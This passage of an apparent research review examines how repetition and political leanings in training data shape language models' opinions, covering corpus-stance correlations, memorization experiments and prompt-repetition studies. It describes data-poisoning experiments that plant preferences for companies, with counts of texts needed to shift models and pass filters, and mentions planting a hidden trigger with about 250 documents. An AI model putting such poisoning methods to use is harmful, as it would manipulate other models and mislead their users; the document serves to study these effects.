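The Olmo models passed this test, since their answers correlated significantly more with Dolma than with the human groups. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-4o, although its training corpus is unknown. The GPT-4o result is less surprising given that three of the five corpora, Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, have very similar leanings. The finding therefore applies to web text in general more than to any particular collection of it.

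Llama-3-70B was an exception. It correlated more strongly with RedPajama, the nearest public equivalent of its training corpus (0.53), than with Democratic respondents (0.48). If RedPajama and the Democrats correlated at 0.5 with each other, this gap would not be significant (t = 0.33). The model's correlation with Democrats would have to be about 0.2 for the gap to reach significance. Llama-3-70B also scored the documents, so the way it interprets the issues may have raised its agreement with every corpus.

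Only T0, an older model, gave answers that correlated significantly with the public as a whole and with nothing else. But that correlation was not significantly different from its correlations with Democrats or with any corpus under the Williams test. The answers of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, didn't correlate significantly with its own corpora, perhaps because the researchers' English keywords missed much of its training data.

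Some of the corpus scores look odd. In two cases about access to Donald Trump's financial records, Dolma's documents averaged 1.56 and 1.51, which would make them strongly opposed to rulings that about 61% of respondents and 85% of Democrats supported. The published example of the scoring prompt, from a case about handguns, rates documents on whether they support letting governments ban them, although the Court had ruled the other way. This may be only an error in the example. But suppose that in some cases the researchers scored both models and corpora against a statement that contradicted the ruling, while the survey figures counted agreement with the ruling. The models would then seem closer to the corpora than to the public, which is the study's main finding, even if they were not.

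### Eight policy issues

In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) sampled documents at random instead of searching for keywords. The first version covered one family of models, and a later revision covers three: Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Two language models labeled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The base models' corpora contained between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The true imbalance may be larger, because in a test on news articles one of the labelers correctly identified only 51% of the left-leaning articles but 73% of the right-leaning ones.

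They also tried a check that did not require labeling each document. Among articles from 94 news outlets of known leaning, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This adds little, because 74 of the 94 outlets, or 79%, were left-leaning, so equal numbers of articles from every outlet would have given almost the same result.

For the comparison with models, they chose eight policy positions and counted the documents that supported each one (S) and opposed it (O). The stance of a corpus is

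(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1, if every document with a position is against, to +1, if every one is in favor. The counts for RefinedWeb, the web corpus they paired with Falcon2, give these scores:

| Policy position | Usual side | Supporting | Opposing | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Left | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society | Left | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
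| Expanded social welfare state | Left | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy | Right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy | Right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

The models' stances came from their responses to statements from European voting advice websites, which help people find the party closest to their views. These are again own answers. The correlations with the corpora were high:

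| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, trained on example answers | The example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final assistant | Pairs of better and worse replies | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

Ceron and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.88 over seven such pairs. Five of the seven involve Olmo 3 at some stage, and giving each family equal weight lowers the average to 0.82. The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only eight points, although Ceron and colleagues call most of them tight. Falcon2's interval runs from a moderate correlation to a nearly perfect one.

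Pythia's result isn't statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the model's many invalid answers. Its answers also showed no clear stance on four of the eight issues. A difference between the corpora probably doesn't explain the result, since the stances in the Pile and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.997.

High correlations are easy to get with this design. Four of the positions are left-wing and four are right-wing, and RefinedWeb favors exactly the four left-wing ones. Based on the counts above, a model that took the left's side on every issue with equal strength, whatever the corpus contained, would have a correlation of 0.91 with RefinedWeb, higher than Falcon2's. So the figures show that models and corpora both lean left, but provide little evidence that a model leans further on the issues where its corpus does.

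There is some evidence that the models' answers follow the training data: law and order was the issue with the weakest stance in the data overall, and the models' answers were weakest there too. Reversing the signs of the four right-wing positions and correlating again would test this on all eight issues, since a general leaning to the left would no longer produce a correlation.

The Supreme Court study is less vulnerable to this problem because it includes Democrats as a comparison. A model that took the liberal side should have matched Democrats about as well as it matched Dolma, but the Olmo models did not. Ceron and colleagues have no survey, so they can't tell a model that follows the corpus from one that follows the public.

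The corpora are also too similar to show whether a model's answers follow its own corpus in particular. The correlation between two corpora's stances averages 0.96, even though the researchers picked model families whose corpora don't overlap.

### What the post-training data add

An assistant's one-sided opinions might come from post-training instead of its corpus, and Ceron and colleagues could check this because the Olmo 3 developers released the data for every stage. Political documents made up 2.46% of the post-training data, compared with an average of 5.4% of the corpora for base models, but they were more one-sided. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.29 to one in the example answers and by 4.47 to one in the pairs of replies. The example answers also took a significantly stronger stance than the corpora on five of the eight issues.

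The base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on the eight issues, though less strongly. This counts against the idea that post-training alone produced the leaning. It doesn't show how much post-training contributed, because both kinds of data favor the same side. The rise in correlation from 0.91 or 0.92 to 0.96 is well within the intervals, and some of it may only reflect cleaner answers, since base models follow instructions poorly.

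Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between Olmo's answers and its post-training data. However, their evidence was limited, because only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in one dataset and only 10 had any in the other.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used a tool to find training documents related to Olmo 2's moral judgments in English. Of the documents it found, 96.4% came from the main training corpus and 2.8% from post-training. But the two post-training sets made up about 0.01% of the total by file size in the data that Ceron and colleagues examined for a smaller Olmo 2 model. If the proportions were similar here, post-training supplied a few hundred times as many matches as its size would predict. Also, a match shows only that an answer resembles a document, and the model might have given the same answer without it.

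### Two looser comparisons from 2026

*From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) repeats the exercise for C4 with 15 political topics. It reports that the corpus leans left, most strongly on social questions such as abortion and gender equality, and is closer to balanced on economic topics. According to a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, the corpus's stances correlated with the answers of Llama-3.2-3B at 0.560 (statistically significant) and with those of Gemma-3-4B at 0.403 (not significant). Llama's answers went in the same direction as C4 on 86.7% of topics, and Gemma's on 80.0%. But the summary lists C4 as supportive on 80% of the topics, so a model that answered yes every time would have matched C4 at least as often as Gemma did. Both correlations are well below those from the eight policy issues and close to those from the Supreme Court cases.

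All of this work measures the answers models give as if for themselves, not their estimates of what other people think. The closest thing to a test of those estimates is a study of popularity. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often the names of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products occurred in 7.4 trillion tokens of Olmo training data. They asked two Olmo models to rate the popularity of each from 0 to 1,000, then to choose the more popular of two. They measured real popularity by visits to Wikipedia pages from July 2015 to the end of 2024.

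The ranking from the larger model's pairwise choices correlated with the corpus counts at 0.795 on average, and its scores correlated with them at 0.753. Wikipedia visits correlated with the counts at 0.755. These figures are inflated because the researchers kept only the 200 most-mentioned and the 200 least-mentioned names of each type from their sample. The correlation for the pairwise ranking falls to 0.509 within the most-mentioned group and 0.308 within the least-mentioned group.

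Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the corpus more closely than they follow Wikipedia page visits. Their published correlations can't establish this because they don't include one between the judgments and the visits. Among the people on the list, the corpus counts correlated at 0.820 with visits and 0.837 with the larger model's ranking, so the correlation between ranking and visits could be anywhere from 0.37 to almost 1. A model that had learned who is famous from other evidence would also agree with the counts, because famous people are mentioned more often.

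Opinions would be a better test, and the Supreme Court survey has already measured public agreement with the rulings. Someone could ask an Olmo model what percentage of Americans agree with each ruling, subtract the surveyed percentage from its answer, and check whether the errors tend toward the opinions in Dolma.

### Counting authors instead of documents

In the example from the beginning, opponents of the policy wrote 80% of the posts but were 40% of the authors. Any of these political studies would count a model that opposed the policy in 80% of its answers as following the corpus. But they all treat each document as if it came from a different author, so their results can't show whether the number of posts caused the model's answers. Their correlations also didn't come from adding or removing copies while keeping the rest of the corpus the same, as training experiments can do.

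Copying could easily affect the scores for court cases, since many outlets reprint the same agency report on a ruling. Xu and colleagues tested how stable their scores were by repeatedly leaving out a random fifth of the documents, and the averages hardly changed. But this test can't detect copies, because leaving out documents at random removes only some of the reprints. If 30 of the 57 documents on a case were reprints of one article, dropping a fifth would still leave about 24 reprints, and the average would stay about the same.

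A better version would calculate the corpus's position on each question twice, once weighting every document equally and once weighting every author equally. The Williams test could then show which position the model's answers follow more closely. The two positions would have to differ across the questions, but a small difference would be enough. If they correlated at 0.9 across 32 questions, the test could barely distinguish a correlation of 0.63 with the model's answers from one of 0.50. If the answers followed the document-weighted position more closely, that would suggest that prolific writers gain influence by writing more, while the opposite result would suggest that the model somehow discounts their extra documents.

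Merging paraphrases, so that 50 rewordings of a press release count as one text, would allow a similar comparison. If the model's answers then matched the corpus less well, repetition would be a plausible reason for the original match. Another possible reason is that the messages people reword may be more persuasive or better written.

Authors are hard to identify in a web corpus, but a count could start with blogs, since each usually has its own address and a single writer. In the Olmo 2 data, Ceron and colleagues found that blogs among the 25 most common sources supplied 17% to 21% of right-leaning documents and 7% to 12% of left-leaning ones. Left-leaning documents came more often from major news outlets, which employ many writers. Counting authors could therefore make these corpora look even more left-leaning than counting documents does.

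## Training experiments that vary how often a claim appears

Researchers can test whether repetition itself changes a model's answers by adding copies of a text to a corpus and comparing the resulting model with one trained without them. If ten copies change the answers more than one copy does, the additional change is a repetition effect, meaning that it comes from the same statement appearing again without a new source. Most experiments of this kind test whether a model can recite the repeated text, though a few test whether it comes to favor the claim.

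### What copies do to memory

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-Neo models the beginnings of passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the Pile, the models' training corpus, and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The models rarely did so for passages with only a few copies, and each doubling of the number of copies raised the success rate by about the same amount. Guessing explains little of this, because GPT-2, which was trained on different text, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

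But Carlini and colleagues studied duplicates that were already in the training data, and text that people copy often may also be easy to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomizing how often each text appeared. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. More copies again improved recall, and the larger models needed fewer copies. The same number of copies led to weaker recall when the corpus was larger.

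Timing mattered too. The finished model did not retain insertions that came only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more when they came only in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Anything developers add late, such as the selected material that Olmo 3's developers used after the main training, may therefore have extra influence.

Reciting a text is different from using what it claims. Wei and colleagues also trained models on many rewordings of made-up biographies instead of exact copies. At high repetition counts, rewording made the larger model better at supplying a person's details from the name alone. Rewording test questions had no such benefit, and a model trained on rewordings of a question failed to answer the original. Still, the biography results suggest that identical spam may mostly teach a model the spammer's wording, while a talking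 point that many pages rephrase does more to teach the claim. Deduplication also tends to miss rephrased text.

Small edits hardly weaken the effect of copying. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted ten versions of a 100-token passage into each of 100 books and continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. They then used the model's prediction penalty to distinguish trained passages from new ones. The score is the chance of ranking a trained passage above a new one, so 0.5 means guessing. Ten exact copies gave 0.90 and a single copy gave 0.59. Replacing four tokens in each version gave 0.87, and replacing 32 gave 0.68.

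If those four changes are spread evenly through the passage, the versions usually share no run of 50 tokens, so deduplication based on exact matches of that length would not remove them. In the Pile, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences that Shilov and colleagues examined also had a near-duplicate that differed by at most four tokens. A form letter with a few personal details changed probably affects a model's memory about as much as an exact copy.

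### What copies do to preference

Graf and colleagues, who measured how many comments remain after filtering, also tested whether repetition changes which side a model favors. They chose three pairs of rival companies: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that all favored the first company, for reasons such as safety, comfort or cost. They mixed 40 of these into web text from Dolma 3, repeating them until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

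Graf and colleagues used the other 20 exchanges to test whether the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favored the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Base models trained without the planted texts favored the promoted company 52% to 55% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.01% | Base model, 0.1% | After post-training, 0.1% |
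|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, or 52 billion tokens for the largest. If each exchange has about 50 tokens, 0.1% of that corpus is about a million texts, or 26,000 copies of each of the 40 exchanges. At 0.001%, the count falls to about 10,000 texts for the largest model and 520 for the smallest.

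In these runs, the number of planted texts predicts the shift better than their share does. The 65-million model at 0.01% and the 709-million model at 0.001% both trained on between 5,000 and 6,000 planted texts, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. With ten times as many texts, they shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. Larger models look more susceptible at the lowest dose in the table when dose is measured by share.

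The share may still matter, because the larger models also had larger corpora. Wei and colleagues found that a larger model remembers more while a larger corpus dilutes each copy, so the two effects could have canceled out. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, a 0.001% share would require about three million such texts to get past the filters, whereas 10,000 might be enough if the count is what matters.

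Graf and colleagues cite an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, whatever the size of the model or corpus. But a trigger is a strange phrase that appears nowhere else, so no other text competes with it, whereas an opinion about Boeing competes with many other opinions about the company.

The shift also stops growing at about 20 points, however many copies are added. The test exchanges gave reasons that the 40 training texts didn't, so the limit may come from how far a model can generalize from 40 texts. Adding new wordings might have shifted the model further than adding copies did.

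### What the drop after post-training means

At 1.3 billion parameters, post-training cut the shift from 19.0 points to 2.6. The post-training data contained none of the planted texts, so ordinary training on conversations can suppress most of a planted preference without targeting it. Larger models kept less of the shift, from 40% in the smallest to 14% in the largest.

The experiment does not establish that this trend holds for the assistants people use. Each of the three pairs had 20 test exchanges, so 2.6 points equals about one and a half exchanges out of 60, and the 709-million-parameter model kept less than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. Today's assistants are far larger than either. Their developers also use reinforcement learning, whereas Graf and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers.

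Part of the drop may also come from the test format. The researchers tested each base model in the format of its planted texts, but tested the post-trained models in a standard chat format. Planted texts without question and answer labels looked least like a chat. They shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter base model by 18.2 points, but the shift was gone after post-training (−0.3). The association could still be in the model and appear with a different kind of prompt.

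The score also does not separate a model's own answers from its estimates of other people's answers. Most of the planted texts praise a product, but some describe what others think, such as "Pilots prefer flying Boeing planes over Airbus." If the test exchanges contain the same mixture, scoring the two kinds separately would be an easy way to get a first hint about the model's estimates of public opinion.

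### When texts contradict each other

Graf and colleagues planted texts on only one side. In most disputes both sides write, and an experiment that includes both needs a baseline for what a model would do if it simply matched the frequencies in its corpus.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, shows that the obvious test gets this wrong. Suppose that half the texts about a sum give the right answer and the other half give ten different wrong answers, equally often. A model that matches frequencies assigns 50% to the right answer and 5% to each wrong one. It favors the right answer in every head-to-head comparison, although it has no preference for truth at all. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible wrong answers:

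share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i)).

A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

Krestnikov trained models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59.0% of the probability. When all the errors followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length. In models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, it stayed within one percentage point of 50%.

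So a consistent falsehood was at no disadvantage, probably because a model can learn a false rule and use it to predict the next wrong answer, just as it can with the true rule, but it can't predict a random error. Krestnikov doesn't consider this settled. One false rule of a different design did do worse, with 55.6% going to the correct solutions, and Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier claim that the outcome depends on how complicated the false rule is.

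When the false rule had no disadvantage to overcome, the models favored whichever solution was more common. They favored the false solution in 72% of pairs when false-rule solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90% at 80 to 20. Random errors had less effect. Even when they outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the correct ones kept 36.1% of the probability, against a baseline of 20%.

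The baseline's arithmetic also applies to opinions, even though most of them aren't correct or incorrect. Suppose 40 posts repeat one slogan, while 60 posts on the other side use ten different wordings, six times each. A model that matches these frequencies gives the slogan a probability of 40% and each opposing wording 6%. The slogan is then the model's most likely sentence, even though most of the posts disagree with it. Coordinated text could therefore dominate a model's replies while making up a minority of the corpus. Researchers who compare one wording from each side would repeat the mistake made in the head-to-head test.

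Krestnikov's models started with no knowledge, but Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, used Qwen2.5 models that had already learned facts such as the capital of France. They trained these models further on texts in the style of news, forums or social media, some of which gave the true answer and some a false one. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave false answers 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and to above 55% when 90% or more were.

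Another 25% to 35% of the answers were unclear. Excluding those, very roughly 10% of the answers were false in the first case and 35% to 50% in the second. The answers thus followed the mix of texts fairly closely, despite what the models already knew. However, this further training used only texts about 52 questions, which is far more concentrated than any web corpus.

### Trust and association

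Repetition can also affect which sources a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, written in different styles. Each version appeared in five wordings. The model favored the newspaper version over the social media version in 60.7% of test statements, and over the novel-style version in 63.9%.

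To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies attributed to two sets of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added texts with no named source, which agreed with the first set up to nine times as often as with the second. The rest had one text from each set and no other texts supporting either. The model favored the first set for these people too, and its preference was stronger when the unsourced texts had agreed with that set by a wider margin. Li and colleagues used the same method to reverse the preference for newspaper style over the style of novels.

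The added texts reworded one claim and contained no independent evidence, but they still worked as corroboration. The benefit also carried over to people about whom no claims had been repeated. This fits Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with tagged definitions. If training on web text has the same effect, outlets that all reprint one talking point might gain credibility on other subjects, though this is a long way to extrapolate from invented biographies.

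In a September 2026 experiment reported in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues studied claims that don't conflict. They invented 50 pairs of people who had four facts in common and trained three existing models on texts about them, updating only the last four layers. The texts linked a shared fact to one person more often than to the other, and the researchers varied this difference from zero to a maximum. They then measured how much it shifted the models' answers toward that person when a question mentioned the fact.

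With no imbalance in frequency, the tilt in the answers was close to zero in all three models. At the maximum imbalance, it reached 0.232 in Qwen2.5, 0.064 in Llama-3.2 and 0.564 in Ministral-3, measured in log-probabilities. Frequency alone therefore shifted the answers, even though the fact was equally true of both people. But the size of the shift differed about ninefold between models, so no single figure represents the effect of repetition.

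How often a claim appears could also distort what a model says about groups. If supporters of two parties like a policy equally but one party's supporters write about it more, a model may come to link the policy with that party.

### An early case where text did carry opinion

Repeated text doesn't always mislead. For *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues started with BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words using only Wikipedia and books. They trained separate copies on a week of coronavirus coverage from CNN, Fox News, the *New York Times* or NPR. Each copy then completed sentences based on Pew survey questions, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". The researchers compared each copy's completions with the answers of people who named its outlet as their main source of news.

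The models' scores correlated with the survey percentages at 0.458, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.553. For BERT without the news coverage, the correlation was 0.274. Much of the higher correlation came from counting synonyms together, so that "required" and "compulsory" added to the score for "necessary". Without this step, the correlation was 0.190, again because of the problem of split wordings.

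The method did much worse on consumer confidence, with an average correlation of 0.104. The correlation was 0.376 for questions about how the national economy had changed, but negative for questions about how people's own finances had changed. This makes sense, because people learn about the national economy from the news but know about their own finances firsthand.

Chu and colleagues compared a model's own answers with those of a real audience. They stress that they did not measure causation, and readers may choose outlets they already agree with. They also didn't vary repetition, since they trained each model on its articles 20 times.

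Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that counting each author once would fix a corpus. The few hundred journalists who wrote the coverage were not a random sample of their audience. Unlike spam that nobody reads, though, their text carried information about the opinions of millions, because those people had read it or had chosen an outlet that suited them.

### The missing experiment

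None of these studies involved asking a trained model how many people hold a view. There seems to be no published experiment in which models are trained on different numbers of copies of an opinion and then asked that question.

Some recent work comes close to testing how training affects models' sense of public consensus. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that such training shifted the beliefs six models chose by 14 to 23 points, on kinds of items not covered in training. But this result concerns the models' own answers, not their estimates of what the public believes. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) describes asking people both relevant questions, whether they agree with a claim and whether they think others would. Of 22 participants, 19 agreed that experience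 is imperative to run a country, and 21 believed that other people would agree.

A proper test would use invented disputes, so that no real poll could help the model. Imagine a fictional town that plans to close its market street to cars. A hundred named residents each post once, 60 in favor and 40 against. The researchers then add c more posts against the plan, so that opposition makes up

(40 + c) / (100 + c)

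of the posts. That is 40% with no extra posts, 57% with 40, 77% with 160 and 92% with 640. The crucial step is to vary who wrote them. With 160 extra posts, the predictions for the model's estimate of opposition would be:

| Extra posts | If the model counts posts | If it counts people |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies under one resident's name | 77% | 40% |
| Rewordings under the same resident's name | 77% | 40% |
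| Rewordings under 160 new names | 77% | 77% |

After training, the researchers would ask the model whether the town should close the street and what percentage of residents oppose the plan. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses real survey questions to take both kinds of measurement from matched pairs of base and post-trained models.

A model's estimates may be off even without repetition, so the useful quantity is how much they move. Let E be the average estimate of opposition and S its share of the posts, with subscripts for the number of extra posts. The weight that the model gives to one person's repetition is

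w = (E_c − E_0) / (S_c − S_0).

A w of 1 means the estimate follows the number of posts, and a w of 0 means extra posts from the same person don't change the estimate. If the average estimate rose from 48% to 63% with 160 copies, w would be 15/37, or about 0.4.

In half of the towns, one news article would report a poll that found 40% opposed. If models learn about public opinion mainly from polls, w should be near zero in those towns and higher in the others.

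The experiment would have 30 conditions, combining five numbers of extra posts (0, 10, 40, 160 or 640), three kinds of authorship, and the presence or absence of a poll. With 50 towns in each condition, it would need about 405,000 posts, or 20 million tokens, which is 0.02% of a 100-billion-token corpus. Wei and colleagues inserted four times as much text into a corpus of that size without harming their models' general abilities. If estimates within a condition had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 50 towns would have a standard error of just under three points.

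The researchers should also make sure the posts in each condition are equally easy to learn. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) describes doing this for book excerpts that appeared 1 to 128 times, by balancing the groups for how predictable the excerpts already were.

The main risk is that a model learns nothing about a town from a hundred short posts. It might then give the same estimate for every town and appear to ignore repetition. To rule this out, the experiment needs some towns where thousands of documents state the percentage outright. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained 8-billion-parameter assistants, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and the assistants often acted on that fact in later tasks. If a model can't report a percentage after that much text, its estimates for the other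 towns are little evidence of how repetition affects it.

The researchers would ask both questions again after post-training. Based on the runs by Graf and colleagues, the model's own leaning on the street closure would probably shrink. Its estimate of the town's opinion might not, because general conversation data would contain nothing to correct a wrong figure for an invented town.

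## Repetition inside the prompt, in people and in models

Training models on different numbers of copies of a text is slow and expensive. It is much easier to put the copies in a prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, and see whether the answer changes. Repeated text in prompts is also a practical problem. Chatbots that search the web read whatever the search returns, and some have cited propaganda sites. Models that summarize public comments may read the same form letter many times.

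Psychologists ran a version of this experiment on people long before anyone tried it on language models. They also asked how many other people share the repeated opinion, a question that most studies of models leave out.

### One person, three comments

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments with American students. In one, 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land. Some students read a single comment in favor, from Jim. Others read three differently worded comments in favor, either all from Jim or one each from Jim, Mark and John. The students then estimated what percentage of the state's homeowners supported the idea.

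| Comments the students read | Average estimate of support |
|---|---|
| One from Jim | 56.9% |
| Three from Jim | 66.0% |
| One each from Jim, Mark and John | 72.2% |

Adding two more speakers raised the estimate by 15.3 points. Adding two more comments from Jim raised it by 9.1 points, or 59% as much. The results were the same among the 137 students who correctly recalled how many people had spoken, so forgetting who said what doesn't explain them. In a similar experiment, 60 students judged whether employees of the music company Napster wanted a chief executive from outside. Three comments from one person had almost as much effect as comments from three people.

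Weaver and colleagues write that one person's repeated opinion was, on average, 90% as influential as the same opinion from three people. This probably overstates the effect, because the figure seems to compare the ratings themselves rather than how much they increased. By that measure, even Jim's single comment would be 79% as influential as three people's comments.

Some of the increase may also have been reasonable. The researchers told the students that the comments were a random sample of the discussion. If three random comments all favor the plan, its opponents probably didn't say much, even if Jim did most of the talking.

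Another of the experiments avoids this problem. 305 students read an email from a member of an invented Belgian party who wanted the party to moderate its position on reproductive rights. For some students, the page also showed two exact copies of the email, as if the software had duplicated it. These students estimated that 44.2% of party members agreed with the writer, while students who saw the email once estimated 38.3%. The difference remained among the 271 students who knew that the copies were identical and came from one person. The copies added no information about the party, so this six-point increase is a repetition effect in the strict sense. It is smaller than the increase in the homeowner experiment.

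Weaver and colleagues think that repetition makes an opinion feel familiar, and that people take this familiarity as a sign that many others share the opinion. To test this, they measured how quickly 196 students recognized words related to open land, such as "tree". Students who had read three comments from Jim recognized these words faster, and students who recognized them faster gave higher estimates. But accounting for recognition speed reduced the coefficient linking repetition to the estimates only from 0.17 to 0.14, so familiarity, at least as they measured it, explains only a small part of the effect.

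Repetition had less effect on people who already knew the group's opinion, at least at first. In one experiment, 110 Harvard students estimated 62.8% support after reading three comments from one member of the Belgian party, compared with 42.7% after one comment. When the same comments came from a Republican, the estimates were 39.3% and 43.0%, not a significant difference, presumably because the students already knew where Republicans stood. An experiment at Princeton used a campus issue on which students knew the usual view. Repetition didn't affect their immediate estimates, but it raised estimates by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when students first spent five minutes reading an unrelated article.

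The Harvard result is consistent with a model that learns public opinion from polls where they exist and otherwise from the volume of posts.

### Agreement among copies

People also misjudge sources that agree only because they copied each other. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments on this. Participants were as confident in a conclusion when several reports all relied on one original source as when the reports relied on independent sources.

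This is not always a mistake, since an outlet that repeats a story may have checked it first. Participants' confidence in a conclusion also differs from their estimate of how many people believe it. The illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, likewise concerns how true a statement seems rather than how many people believe it. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that puts the average size of this effect at half a standard deviation. Most research on repetition in prompts has looked for similar effects in models, so it concerns what a model accepts as true.

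### More text or more sources

Schuster and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether models respond to the number of sources or to the amount of text. They tested 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and things, such as two different nationalities for the same woman. The prompt showed each version in a small table, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to each answer. They ran every prompt in both orders because models often favor an answer for its position.

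The researchers measured the influence of sources as the probability of an answer when the tables included sources minus its probability when the tables had none. Most models favored an invented government agency over an invented social media user. The researchers then strengthened the social media side in three ways and measured how far the models' preferences moved.

| Social media side | Copies of the table | Users | Average shift (points) |
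|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 |
| Two users named above one table | 1 | 2 | 6.2 |
| One user, with the table shown twice | 2 | 1 | 30.0 |

Repeating the table shifted preferences about five times as much as adding a second user did. When the table appeared twice, attributing the copies to two users instead of one added only 3.9 points. All 13 models favored the repeated version.

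These were questions of fact, but the same weighting would seriously distort judgments of public opinion. A model that gives a second copy five times the weight of a second name would underestimate support for a petition with many signatures and overestimate support for a spammed opinion.

### Why an instruction was not enough

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess each source's credibility, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved the models back toward their original preferences, but in most cases not far enough to restore the original ranking of sources. The instruction weakened the effect of one user's repetition more than the effect of two users with a table each, so the models made some use of the distinction between the two cases.

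The experiment doesn't establish why the instruction fell short. One possible reason is that the researchers read the answer probabilities directly, so the models couldn't write out a comparison of the sources first. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction is also unrealistic, because ordinary users would rarely think to include it.

They had more success with fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrow task. They started with two copies of Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and answered prompts without repetition. They trained the other, the student, to match the teacher's answers both on those prompts and on versions with a repeated table. The training penalty was

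0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition),

where D measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities. The larger weight pushes the student to ignore the extra table, and the smaller one keeps its other preferences in place.

When the prompt set a government source against a table with no source, combining fine-tuning with a reminder to consider credibility cut the repetition effect by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The training had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to new types of source. Schuster and colleagues did not test the method on other models or on more realistic documents.

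Such training could make a model worse at judging public opinion. After the training, the model treated two users who each had a table more like two users who shared one. That makes sense if the second user only copied the first, but it could hide real agreement, as excessive deduplication could.

### Reprints from different outlets

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. They inspected 150 matching pairs. In 52, both outlets had used the same news agency story, and in 40 the outlets had the same owner. Another 27 were false matches caused by text such as login notices.

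They then tested how four models respond to such copies. They showed each model 80 false claims about invented people, written as reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
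| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
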